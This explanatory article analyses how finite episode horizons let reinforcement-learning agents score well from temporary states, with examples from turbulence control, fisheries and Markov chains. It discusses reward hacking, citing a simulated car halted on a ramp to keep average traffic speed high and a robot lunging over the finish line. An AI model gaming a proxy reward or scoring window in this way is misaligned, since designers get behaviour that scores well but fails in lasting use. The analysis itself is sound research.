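# Episode horizon artifacts: how temporary states let agents score well in chaotic and slow-settling environments

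## Episodes, horizons and systems that settle slowly

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts on an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Designers nearly always train and score the agent over episodes, which are runs of limited length, and return the environment to a starting state after each one. An episode horizon artifact is a high score that results from when scoring stops and would shrink or reverse if the run continued. The term is not established, and researchers study the phenomenon under several names, including end effects, myopic bias and scope misspecification.

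In an invented example, a controller reduces drag in a turbulent channel flow by blowing and sucking small amounts of fluid through the wall. Its score is the average drag reduction over 600 units of time. Controller A cuts drag by a steady 25%. Controller B cuts it by only 10% for the first 400 units, but by then it has brought the flow into an unusually calm state, and drag is 70% below normal for the last 200 units. B scores higher, with an average of 30%. After scoring stops, the turbulence returns and B goes back to 10% permanently. The two would have tied over 800 units, and A would have scored higher over any longer period.

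Nobody ran that experiment, but the physics in it is ordinary. In laminar flow, fluid moves in smooth layers. In turbulent flow, it breaks into eddies that greatly increase drag, the friction between the fluid and the wall. Relaminarization is the return of a turbulent flow to the smooth, low-drag state. *Destabilizing turbulence in pipe flow* (Kühnen, Song and colleagues, 2017) puts friction losses in pipes and hydraulic networks at roughly 10% of the world's electricity use. It reports that flattening the velocity profile across a pipe made turbulence collapse and cut friction by as much as 95%, and that the flow then stayed laminar. Other methods suppress turbulence only temporarily. *Relaminarization by steady modification of the streamwise velocity profile in a pipe* (Kühnen, Scarselli and colleagues, 2018) reviews earlier work on accelerated flows and on fluid injected through porous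 walls. It notes that turbulence always came back further on, so "relaminarization" described "an intermediate but not the final result". Controller B's 70% is also within what physics allows. For a simulated channel, *Deep reinforcement learning for turbulent drag reduction in channel flows* (Guastoni, Rabault and colleagues, 2023) gives full relaminarization as the upper limit, a 73.9% cut in drag, and adds that perhaps no control law can reach it.

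### What the agent maximizes, and for how long

Sonoda, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Strategies for Reducing Skin Friction Drag*, trained a controller of this sort in simulation, and their set-up illustrates the basic terms. The policy is the rule that determines what the agent does from what it observes. Here it takes the velocity of the fluid a short distance above the wall and sets the strength of blowing or suction at the wall underneath. The reward at each moment is the negative of the friction coefficient. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, and training aims to increase this sum rather than the reward at any one moment.

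An episode in that work lasts 600 wall time units, which is the training horizon. (A wall time unit is the fluid's kinematic viscosity divided by the square of the friction velocity, a natural time scale for the eddies near the wall.) The evaluation horizon is the length of the run used to score the finished policy. In practice the two are often the same, but they need not be. Sonoda's group chose the episode length with some care, warning that too short an episode produces a policy effective only in the initial transient, the period before the flow's statistics settle.

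The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets a second, less visible horizon. Most methods multiply a reward *k* steps in the future by γ^*k*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the rule of thumb that γ = 1 − 1/*T* makes the agent plan for about *T* steps. By this rule, γ = 0.95 corresponds to 20 steps, or two seconds if each step lasts a tenth of a second, so an agent can be short-sighted even in a very long episode. Raising γ can cause a different problem. Sonoda and colleagues used 0.99 and remarked that with too large a value the agent tends to do nothing, since inaction at least avoids raising the drag.

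Whether a finite horizon does harm depends on the task. Some tasks, such as a chess game or a race, end on their own. Others would go on indefinitely, but the designer cuts them off for convenience, because fresh starts expose the agent to more varied situations. A pipeline, for example, still has drag after 600 time units. For these continuing tasks, the natural objective is the long-run average reward per step. The next section explains how a finite score relates to that average.

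The trouble is that software easily confuses the two. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, wrote the return of an episode with time limit *T* as

$$G_{t:T} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} R_T ,$$

which simply stops at *T*. An equivalent description is that at time *T* the environment falls into an absorbing state, one that it never leaves and that pays zero reward for ever. For a race that is a fair account of the world. For the pipeline it is false, and an agent that learns from it learns that nothing after *T* matters. Pardo's group called this a common mistake.

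### Two clocks

An episode can last many times longer than a chaotic system stays predictable and still be far too short. Such a system has at least two timescales, and it can take much longer to settle than to become unpredictable.

In a chaotic system, small differences between starting states grow exponentially, so forecasts fail even when the rules are deterministic. The Lyapunov time is how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). An error a thousand times too small to notice becomes noticeable after about seven Lyapunov times. The Lyapunov time is about five million years for the Solar System and typically two seconds for chaotic oscillations in a fluid.

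Mixing time measures something else: how long the system takes to forget where it started, in the statistical sense. Riemer, Raparthy and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning In Environments With Polynomial Mixing Times*, gave the standard definition,

$$t_{\text{mix}}^{\pi}(\epsilon) = \min\Big\{h : \max_{s_0} d_{\text{TV}}\big(P^{\pi}(s_h = \cdot \mid s_0),\, \mu^{\pi}\big) \le \epsilon\Big\}.$$

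The distance *d*_TV compares the state probabilities after policy π has run for *h* steps from the worst possible starting state *s*₀ with the long-run probabilities μ^π. It is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. The mixing time is the first *h* at which this distance falls to the tolerance ε, by convention one quarter. A variant closer to the present subject, the ε-return mixing time, is the number of steps a run needs for its average reward to come within ε of the long-run average and stay there, whatever the starting state.

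Riemer and colleagues stressed that both quantities depend on the policy as well as the environment. A horizon that is ample for the uncontrolled flow may therefore be too short for the same flow under a new controller, and nobody knows that controller's mixing time before it is trained.

The Lyapunov time can be much shorter than the initial transient. For a turbulent channel at a friction Reynolds number of 180 (a measure of how vigorous the turbulence is), *Characteristics of the leading Lyapunov vector in a turbulent channel flow* (2018) reports an error growth rate of about 0.021 per wall time unit, which gives a Lyapunov time of about 48 units. Guastoni and colleagues report an initial transient of about 500 units at the same Reynolds number, in a channel with one solid wall instead of two. A 600-unit episode at that Reynolds number would therefore last about 12 Lyapunov times but only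 slightly longer than the transient.

Thermal convection is a more extreme case. When a box of water is heated from below and cooled from above, a large roll forms, with turbulence superimposed on it, and occasionally reverses direction. In *Flow reversals in thermally driven turbulence*, Sugiyama, Ni and colleagues (2011) timed the reversals in flat laboratory cells up to 25 centimetres tall. They found roughly one an hour at moderate thermal driving and one in two days at strong driving. The water takes about half a minute to go round, so two days is some 5,500 turnovers. Their computer simulations, averaged over as many as 2,600 turnovers, showed no reversals above a certain driving strength, but the experiment, which ran past 10,000 turnovers, recorded two at about three times that strength. They attributed the difference to the longer observation, presumably rightly, though the simulated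 cell was also strictly two-dimensional and the real one was not. *Stochastic Lorenz dynamics and wind reversals in Rayleigh-Bénard Convection* (2026) describes an experiment with a cylindrical cell in which Sreenivasan's group recorded for 5.5 days, about 16,000 circuits of the fluid, to get reliable statistics on reversals. Someone who watched such a cell for ten minutes would see plenty of chaos and conclude that the roll only turns one way.

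*Dynamical Glass and Ergodization Times in Classical Josephson Junction Chains* (2018), a study of coupled superconducting grains, treats the Lyapunov time as only a lower bound on the ergodization time, the time that running averages take to converge on their long-run values. The gap between the two times depends on the system. *Thermalization of Classical Weakly Nonintegrable Many-Body Systems* (2022) reports that, as a system approaches a regular, non-chaotic limit, the ratio of settling time to Lyapunov time grows quickly in a model with short-range coupling but stays practically constant with long-range coupling. A short Lyapunov time therefore does not show whether a system settles quickly or extremely slowly.

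### When a fading gain is an artifact

A policy's result is an episode horizon artifact if the score rises during the episode, the state that raised it decays after the episode ends, and the designer wanted performance that lasts. A transient exploit is learned behaviour that earns its score in this way. The word "exploit" does not imply intent.

Whether a last-moment gain is an artifact depends on whether the task requires lasting performance. In the Last Moment problem, devised by Pardo and colleagues, an agent can wait in one place for no reward or jump to another for a reward of 1. The second place is a trap that gives a reward of −1 on every later step. With a time limit, the best plan is to wait and jump on the very last step, for a total of 1. If the run continued for ten more steps, the total would be −9, but the plan is still correct because jumping just before the timeout is the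 stated aim of the game. The same group trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on 300-step episodes and let it observe the time remaining. It learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over the line, a "photo finish". That behaviour is right for a sprinter but a fault in a delivery robot, and the two could have identical score curves, so judging it requires knowing what the machine is for.

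An agent can score well from a temporary state without knowing when the episode ends. It does need a clock, or a substitute such as distance travelled, to time a jump to the last step, so an agent without one cannot master the Last Moment problem. But a policy can also produce a burst of improvement when control first switches on, or slowly push the flow towards a calm state that happens to arrive late in the episode. Training rewards either policy if the episode ends before the benefit fades. Turbulence controllers that see only local velocities seem more likely to benefit in this way than by timing their actions.

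### Faulty window or faulty formula

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it its first formal treatment. Let *J*₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the proxy, the reward that the agent actually trains on, and *J*₂(π) its return under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

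$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

The proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders. For example, a cleaning robot's owner might care equally about three rooms but reward it only for cleaning the attic. The robot then earns more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would rather have those two rooms clean.

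Let *J*₁ be the average drag reduction over 600 time units and *J*₂ the average over an endless run. Controllers A and B are such a pair. A scores 25 on both measures, while B scores 30 on *J*₁ and 10 on *J*₂. So a window can be hackable even when the reward formula is correct, as it is here, because the designer cares about drag and the simulation measures it correctly at every instant.

Formally, the distinction between a faulty window and a faulty reward formula is only bookkeeping, because an absorbing state with zero reward turns any window into a reward function, provided that the state includes a clock. In practice, the two faults need different repairs. If the window is at fault, the designer can leave the reward per step alone and correct the ranking by running the same policies for longer. If the formula is at fault, a longer run only produces more of the wrong behaviour. *The Effects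 of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated self-driving car trained to keep average traffic speed high on a motorway with a merging lane. Larger models learned to halt the car on the ramp, so that nobody on the main road had to slow down, while the passengers on the ramp waited. Scoring that policy for a week would not expose the fault, because average speed would stay high all week. The designers wanted short commutes, but the formula did not include commute time.

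Pan and colleagues also sorted misspecified rewards into wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope. Wrong scope, where the proxy measures the right thing over a restricted domain ("e.g. time, space"), is the nearest existing name for a bad window. Only one of their nine test cases is a scope error, and its restriction is spatial, since the reward counts vehicle speed only near the merge. They did not test truncation in time.

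Hackability alone is not much reason for a designer to worry about a window. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stationary policies (those whose choices depend only on the current state), two non-constant rewards avoid being hackable only if they rank every policy identically. Practically every finite window ranks some policies differently from the long run, so it fails this test. They acknowledged that the definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", since training may never find the policies that the window and the long run rank in opposite order.

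*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more forgiving definition. It starts from a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving, and requires only that proxy and true reward correlate positively over the states and actions that this policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts the same definition. Whether controller B counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the base policy. It does not count if the base policy leaves the flow uncontrolled, since drag ends up permanently 10% lower, but it does if the base policy is controller A. B's score overstates its lasting performance threefold in both cases, so an episode horizon artifact can occur without reward hacking in this sense.

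### Exploit or luck

A policy can also score well in a short run by chance. Pipe flow at low speed sometimes becomes laminar for a while without any control, so Kühnen and colleagues, in their 2018 experiments, kept the Reynolds number in the narrowed section of pipe above about 3,000. Below roughly 2,800, they could not have distinguished the effect of their device from a spontaneous return to laminar flow.

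An exploit recurs across different starting states because training has made the actions behind it more likely, whereas luck averages out. Repeated runs can't separate the two if they all start from the same state. In the channel environment of Guastoni and colleagues, every episode begins by default from the same flow field. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulation then replays the same lucky spell each time, so a hundred repetitions give no more information than one. Selection can also make luck look like an exploit. If a designer trains fifty policies and keeps the one with the best short, noisy score, the winner probably owes part of its lead to chance rather than to a learned exploit. Its score will tend to drop on new starting states even over a window of the same length, while a true exploit will hold up there and fail only when the run is extended.

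## How a finite score divides into a lasting rate and a temporary gain

For a fixed policy, we can use simple algebra to split the total reward into a part that grows in proportion to the length of the run and a part that stays bounded. From these we can calculate exactly how far the score will fall on a longer run.

The algebra applies to a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in its environment, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Suppose that there are finitely many states, that the policy also looks only at the current state, and that the system settles into the same long-run behaviour wherever it starts. The policy then has a single long-run average reward per step, the gain *g*. Its bias function *h* gives, for each state *s*, the total extra reward, relative to the gain, that comes from starting there:

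$$h(s) = \lim_{T\to\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(r_t - g)\,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The sum stays finite because the expected reward approaches *g* as the system settles. *Average-reward model-free reinforcement learning* (Dewanto, Dunn and colleagues, 2020) describes the bias as a "transient" reward, which the agent earns before the system reaches its steady state.

One step from state *s* earns *r*(*s*) and leads to a next state *s*′, which has a bias of its own. So *h*(*s*) equals *r*(*s*) − *g* plus the expected value of *h*(*s*′), and rearranging gives

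$$r(s) = g + h(s) - \mathbb{E}[h(s')].$$

Now add this up along a run of *T* steps. The bias of every state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is the expected total reward:

$$J_T(s_0) = T g + h(s_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(s_T)].$$

Boone (2023) proves the same identity in matrix form in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?* The bias works like savings. A household's spending over a year equals its wages plus the fall in its savings, so working out the wages from the spending requires knowing the savings balance at the start and end of the year.

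A score can therefore exceed the gain because the run started in a rich state or because it stopped in a depleted one. Suppose a motor earns 1 per step while it runs and 0 while it cools, and the policy repeatedly runs it for 100 steps, until it overheats, then rests it for 100. The gain is 0.5, but a 100-step window that starts with a cold motor averages 1. Of the 50 units of surplus, 25 come from starting cold (*h* = 25) and 25 from stopping hot (*h* = −25). (Because this system cycles forever, the limit that defines *h* has to be an average over run lengths.) A policy that knows how many steps remain can finish hot every time, an end effect well known in optimal control theory.

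A state can have a high bias before any extra reward arrives, because the bias counts reward still to come. In the earlier example, drag controller B spent 400 time units at an ordinary 10% before a calm spell of 200 units at 70%. Its starting flow already had a bias of (70 − 10) × 200 = 12,000, so its score over the 600 units was 10 + 12,000/600 = 30%. If a run starts from a state drawn at random from the policy's long-run behaviour, the bias terms for its start and end states cancel on average, whatever the run's length, so a short run's score is noisy but not inflated.

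### Two policies that change places

A simpler pair of policies shows how slowly the temporary part fades. Policy A earns 0.30 per step. Policy B starts in a state where it earns 0.55 per step. At each step it has a 1/200 chance of leaving that state for good, after which it earns 0.20 per step.

B's gain is 0.20. Its good state lasts 200 steps on average and pays 0.35 more than the gain, so the bias of that state is 0.35 × 200 = 70, and the bias of the poor state is zero. After *T* steps B is still in the good state with probability 0.995^*T*, and the identity gives an average score of

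$$0.20 + \frac{70\,(1 - 0.995^{T})}{T}.$$

B's average reward per step is about 0.42 over 200 steps, 0.31 over 600 and 0.25 over 1,500, and it stays above A's until about step 676. An engineer who scored both policies over 600 steps, three times the average duration of the good state, would still choose B, even though it earns a third less than A per step in the long run.

The identity also limits how far the average score can be from the gain. Both bias terms lie between the smallest and largest values of *h*, so the difference is at most the range of *h* divided by *T*, as Boone shows. B's range is 70 and the two gains are 0.10 apart, so the bound guarantees the right ranking from 700 steps onwards, only slightly later than the true crossing. The bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/*T*, so B's average takes about 7,000 steps to come within 0.01 of its gain.

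Slow mixing can enlarge the range. The bias of B's good state is its extra reward multiplied by its expected duration, so halving the escape rate doubles the bias. For a family of examples with rewards between 0 and 1, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) bounds the bias of a temporary state by the expected time before the system leaves it. For systems that keep returning to every state under every policy, Boone similarly shows that the range is at most the longest expected travel time between two states multiplied by the spread of the rewards. Both results are only upper bounds, and a system that drifts slowly among states with equal rewards has a range of zero.

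### How long the average takes to settle

Ordinary mixing time is therefore a slightly wrong measure of when the score becomes reliable. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the ε-return mixing time for this purpose. It is the time after which the expected average reward stays within ε of its long-run value. Policy B's ordinary mixing time, at the usual tolerance of one quarter, is 277 steps, because by then the probability of still being in the good state has fallen to 25%. Its return mixing time is 677 steps for ε = 0.10 and about 1,400 for ε = 0.05. It is longer because the probability of still being in the good state falls exponentially, while the early rewards stay in the average and are only diluted. So scores from an episode as long as the mixing time, or even twice as long, can still rank A and B wrongly. The return mixing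 time can also be the shorter of the two. Kearns and Singh point out that a policy may settle quickly on a set of states with a common payoff and then take very long to spread out among them.

Kearns and Singh's two-state example is the reverse of policy B. It starts in a state with no reward and has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to one with high reward, so a short run underestimates its long-run reward rate. They concluded that policies with high early returns and policies with high eventual returns are "simply incomparable" over a finite time. They asked a learner to compete only with policies whose return mixing time is at most *T*, and gave an algorithm that does so in a number of actions polynomial in *T*. Someone who will run a pipeline for years can compare A and B, and A is better. The restriction is still sensible for that person, because with *T* = 600 and ε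 = 0.10 it admits A, which settles at once, and excludes B.

Return mixing times also grow with the environment. Riemer and colleagues studied families of environments that grow without limit and contain regions that the agent does not immediately leave. As such a region grows, the best policy stays there longer on each visit, and the starting state affects the whole system for longer. They proved that the mixing time in any such family grows at least as fast as some positive power of the number of states.

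They then measured the effect in an environment that combines seven Atari games and switches between them at random after a set number of steps, using a ready-trained policy for each game. The return mixing time rose roughly linearly with the number of games and with the time spent on each. With seven games and 10,000 steps per visit, the average reward over 70,000 steps was still not within 30% of its long-run value. They extrapolated that a common research set-up, with six games of 50 million steps each, would need about 5 billion steps to get within 10% and 15 billion to get within 5%.

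Those two figures call for some caution because they extrapolate by a factor of more than a thousand from measurements whose longest visit was 30,000 steps. The switching schedule also makes slow mixing almost inevitable in these tests. On the other hand, Riemer's group averaged over starting states, while the definition uses the worst one, which would make the estimates too low.

### Discounting is a soft horizon

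Discounting has no sharp cut-off, so it might seem to avoid the problem. To put a discounted total on a per-step scale, multiply it by 1 − γ. A then scores 0.30 at every discount factor, and B scores

$$0.20 + 0.35\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1 - 0.995\,\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99, the value Sonoda's group used for turbulence control, B scores about 0.43. B scores lower than A only when γ exceeds about 0.998, which corresponds to a nominal horizon of 500 steps.

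Boone's proof shows why discounting has the same fault. A discounted score is a weighted average of ordinary window scores of every length, with the heaviest weight on windows of about 1/(1 − γ) steps. Its error therefore has the same bound as before, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of *T*. For A and B, the bound guarantees the right ranking above γ = 0.9986, which is again slightly stricter than necessary. Discounting over an endless run removes the incentive to time an action for the last step, since there is no last step, but it doesn't remove the incentive to exploit a temporary state.

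Riemer and colleagues repeat an argument from the literature that discounting does not affect the ordering of policies when the discounted score is averaged over the states that each policy visits in the long run. This is consistent with the example, because in the long run B is always in its poor state and so scores 0.20 at any discount factor. The argument rarely applies to a learning algorithm, which improves its choice of action from whatever state the agent is in. Riemer and colleagues split the value of a state into a transient part and a long-run part, and proved that the usual improvement step, which relies on the agent's current estimates of future reward, guarantees progress only in the transient part.

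### Blackwell optimality

In a finite problem, a high enough discount factor always gives the right answer. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor between some value below 1 and 1. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) describes the classical picture, where the discount factors from 0 to 1 fall into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. Policies A and B give two segments, which meet near 0.998.

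There are finitely many segments because the discounted value of a fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, and two such curves can cross only finitely often. After the last crossing, the order of the policies never changes. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies how close to 1 the discount factor must be to pass this point, called the Blackwell threshold. A Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest possible gain and, among policies with that gain, the highest bias, so a temporary gain still counts, but only as a tie-breaker.

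The threshold can be too close to 1 to be useful. Allamigeon and colleagues cite examples with *n* states in which the nominal horizon 1/(1 − γ) at the threshold is on the order of 2^(*n*/3), so 60 states can require about a million steps. Computing a discounted solution takes longer as 1/(1 − γ) rises, and it is not known whether any polynomial-time algorithm can find Blackwell-optimal policies. These are worst cases, and a much shorter nominal horizon is often enough for someone who wants only the highest gain. If every move is deterministic and the rewards are whole numbers no larger than *W*, a nominal horizon of 8*Wn*³ is enough. Boone gives a threshold for the highest gain in random environments too, but it depends on the gap between the best gain and the others and on the ranges of the bias functions. A designer can compute a version of it from a complete table of transition probabilities,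 but nobody has such a table for a turbulent flow.

The preference for early reward is useful in some tasks. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) wanted language models to solve mathematics problems with less written reasoning, so they discounted the reward for a correct answer by the number of reasoning tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). They proved that, with γ close enough to 1, the optimal policy is the one with the shortest answers among the most accurate policies. In experiments, their models wrote substantially shorter answers and were as accurate as models trained without discounting. If γ is too low, discounting favors a fast but unreliable policy. For example, when γ is below 0.9, a policy that is right nine times in ten scores higher than one that is always right but takes one step longer.

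### Learning the long-run average directly

Average-reward learning drops the discount factor and maximizes the gain. The agent keeps a running estimate ĝ of its average reward and subtracts it from every reward it receives. In the version of Q-learning that Dewanto and colleagues survey, the estimated value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s* moves a little at each step towards

$$r - \hat g + \max_{a'} Q(s', a').$$

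*Q* then estimates a bias, so the extra reward from a temporary state is counted separately from lasting performance. At its best, this meets the needs of a continuing task, because it ranks A above B by construction and the designer doesn't have to choose a horizon. *EVAL* (2025) cites studies in which average-reward algorithms did better than discounted ones on simulated robot-control tasks.

But the agent still has to estimate *g* from a finite amount of data, so the choice of horizon still matters. Many of the methods with proven guarantees require a bound on the mixing time as an input. In *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) avoided this requirement by running simulations from every state at once until all of them merge, which yields an unbiased sample of the steady state. Each sample takes a number of steps of the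 order of the mixing time multiplied by the number of states. The common alternative is to guess how many steps to run. On a toy chain with a mixing time of 4, they found that stopping after 2 or 4 steps biased the estimated average reward, while stopping after 30 removed most of the bias but wasted most of the steps.

Even knowing the mixing time may not help much. *Towards Global Optimality for Practical Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Patel, Suttle and colleagues, 2024) examines an earlier algorithm that divides training into blocks. The block length depends on the mixing time, the time needed to reach every state and the total number of training steps. If both times are 10 steps, a single block fits only if training lasts more than a trillion steps. The paper proves that a different algorithm converges to the best policy without needing the mixing time as an input. This algorithm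 draws the length of each run at random. Most runs are short, and the occasional long ones get extra weight to correct the bias of the short ones. The paper tests it only on a small grid world, where it collected more reward than the earlier method.

Noise further increases the number of steps needed. Successive steps of a slow system are nearly identical, and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) estimates that each independent observation takes about one mixing time. Telling apart two actions whose average rewards differ by ε then takes around *t*_mix/ε² steps. With B's mixing time of 277 steps, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 2.8 million steps.

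Practitioners often keep discounting and raise γ instead, which creates a numerical difficulty. At γ = 0.999, the good and poor states of policy B have discounted values of about 258 and 200. Only the difference matters for choosing actions, but the agent also has to learn the large common part. Reward centering removes most of this common part by subtracting an estimate of the average reward. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) found that centering improved all five standard algorithms tested. With centering, performance still declined as γ approached 1, but much less sharply than without it. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports the same for some of its tasks.

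Wan and colleagues also found a strong reason to keep using episodes. They ran four algorithms on five simulated robot tasks that never reset, and in three of the tasks no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most runs. Adding a small random chance of a reset helped greatly. On Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the best reset setting improved one algorithm's result, measured relative to random behaviour, by nearly 1,400%. Resets pulled the agent out of dead ends and kept it in a manageable part of the state space. Without them, the angle of Swimmer's front segment drifted to about −50 radians, so the agent kept receiving values it had never seen. When the group expressed the angle within a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved several-fold without resets. Episodes can therefore be necessary for learning a task even when they produce misleading scores.

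So far every policy has had one long-run average. Some systems have several long-run regimes, and an early choice decides which one the agent ends up in. For example, a robot may descend a slope too steep to climb back up. The long-run average then depends on the starting state, and running longer does not correct a bad choice. In *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, Yu and Heidt (2026) present what they believe are the first average-reward algorithms for such problems that need almost no model of the environment and do not use discounting. The algorithms sort the states into regions where the agent can stay indefinitely, learn the best average within each, and then learn whether to stay or leave. They still require knowledge of which states each action can lead to, and the proofs cover only finite problems.

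Yu and Heidt also found the opposite fault to an episode horizon artifact. Their first algorithm finds the highest gain but can perform poorly in the early phase, because a finite loss doesn't affect the gain. A policy that wasted a million steps and then earned 0.30 for ever would tie with A. Two further algorithms that account for the bias did consistently better in the early phase.

Theory has moved quickly on the cost of learning. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, settled, up to constant factors, how many samples the problem requires when a simulator can start from any state. For *S* states, *A* actions, an error of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number is of the order of

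$$\frac{S A H}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta},$$

where *H* is one more than the range of the best policy's bias function. The quantity that limits the error of a finite score therefore also sets the price of learning. Their method for reaching this figure solves a discounted problem with γ tuned to *H*, but earlier work that they cite comes within logarithmic factors of it without knowing *H* beforehand.

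An agent can thus learn a good policy without knowing the range, but certifying that a window is long enough is harder. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to compute a tight upper bound on the best policy's range in every environment. The proof compares two almost identical environments. In one, the best policy has a gain of 0.5 and a range of 0.5. In the other, a different policy is better by a tiny ε, and its range can be arbitrarily large. Until the agent has enough data to detect ε, it cannot tell which environment it is in. A good simulator does not remove the difficulty, because the range in a nominal model can differ from the range under the worst small error in that model (*Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

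## What optimal control theory says about the end of a horizon

The calculations so far took the policy as given. Optimal control theory instead computes the actions that maximize a score over a finite horizon, for a system with known equations. Under the best plan for a long horizon, the system typically moves to an efficient steady state, stays near it for most of the time, and leaves shortly before the end. This pattern is called the turnpike property, and the final departure is called the leaving arc.

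The economists Dorfman, Samuelson and Solow coined the name "turnpike" in 1958, in a study of economic growth. It refers to a fast toll road, which is worth a detour if the journey is long enough. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, note that Ramsey and von Neumann had observed the phenomenon earlier.

### A fishery that closes on a known date

Faulwasser and Grüne (2020), in *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control*, illustrate the property with a fishing problem from 1973. The state *x* is the density of fish, the control *u* is the fishing rate, and the catch is their product. With their numbers, and with the signs changed so that the fleet maximizes a profit, the problem is

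$$\max_{u}\int_0^T (2xu - x - 2u)\,dt, \qquad \dot x = x\,(5 - x - u), \qquad 0 \le u \le 5.$$

Without fishing, the density rises towards 5. To hold it steady at *x*, the fleet must fish at the rate 5 − *x*, which earns 11*x* − 2*x*² − 10 per unit of time. The turnpike is the most profitable steady state, with a density of 2.75, a fishing rate of 2.25 and a profit of 5.125 per unit of time.

Faulwasser and Grüne solved the problem for starting densities of 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5 and horizons of 1.0 to 1.2. In all three plans, the fleet first brings the stock to a density of 2.75. If the density starts lower, the fleet stays in port, and if it starts higher, the fleet fishes at the maximum rate of 5. It then fishes at 2.25 until near the end, when it switches to the maximum rate for the remaining time.

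At the maximum rate the density falls as *ẋ* = −*x*², so the last burst, which lasts 0.23 units of time, cuts the density by 39%, from 2.75 to 1.68. It earns 0.93 more than steady fishing would in the same time. If the fishery then stayed open, the quickest way to restore the density would be to stop fishing for 0.18 units of time, which would lose 1.29 in profit. The burst therefore loses 0.36 overall, but the lost profit comes after scoring has stopped. In the terms of the previous section, the bias of the final state is 1.29 lower than that of the steady state.

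The burst is optimal because the objective gives no value to fish that remain at time *T*. At the steady density, one extra unit of stock is worth 1.27 in future profit. Each unit of extra fishing effort brings in 3.5 but removes 2.75 units of stock, which are worth 2.75 × 1.27 = 3.5, so the fleet has no reason to change its rate. But the value of a unit of stock must fall to zero by time *T*, and once it starts to fall, extra effort brings in more than the lost stock is worth, so the fleet profits most by fishing at the maximum rate. If the owner wants the fishery to last, the objective is wrong to give the remaining fish no value.

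The burst is no smaller when the horizon is longer. Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues (2023) point out in *Entry and Leaving Arcs of Turnpikes* that when the final state is free, the leaving arc always ends in the same place, whatever the starting state and however long the horizon. In a model of a shallow lake, they found that plans for horizons between 51 and 63 time units had practically identical leaving arcs, which began later when the horizon was longer. For a fleet that starts at the steady density, the burst raises the average profit by 18% when *T* = 1 and by 1.8% when *T* = 10. In both cases the fleet leaves a density of 1.68 behind.

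A short horizon also distorts the choices of a fleet that cannot adjust its fishing to the time left. Suppose the fleet can only pick a density, fish down to it at full speed and hold it there. If it starts at 2.75 and the score covers one unit of time, the best choice is 2.44. That earns an average of 5.32, which is above the maximum lasting profit of 5.125, but the lasting profit at 2.44 is only 4.93. The over-fishing never stops, because the fleet holds that density. A longer horizon does help in this case. With *T* = 10, the best choice is 2.72, and the lasting profit is within 0.1% of the maximum.

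### How long the distortion lasts

In many problems the distance from the steady state shrinks exponentially as one moves away from either end of the horizon. The exponential turnpike estimate puts this as

$$\|x(t)-\bar x\| + \|u(t)-\bar u\| \;\le\; C\left(e^{-\nu t} + e^{-\nu (T-t)}\right),$$

where *x̄* and *ū* are the steady state and its control. The first exponential covers the approach and the second covers the leaving arc. What matters is that *C* and ν do not depend on *T*. It follows that the plan spends at most (2/ν) ln(2*C*/ε) units of time further than ε from the steady state, however long the run. A run ten times as long has about the same amount of distortion, spread over ten times as much score.

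Püttschneider, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits*, give an example that can be worked out by hand. The state starts at 0 and follows *x*′ = 2*x* + *w*, so without the control *w* it doubles at each step. Each step costs (*x* − 2)² + *w*². The best steady state is *x* = 1 with *w* = −1, and the optimal plans for horizons from 5 to 40 steps all approach it. In a long plan, the last five states are about 1.09, 1.24, 1.62, 2.62 and 5.24, so the distance from 1 grows by a factor of about 2.6 at each step. The last control is zero because it affects only the final state, which isn't included in the cost. That final state is more than twice the target of 2, and without control it would double again at the next step.

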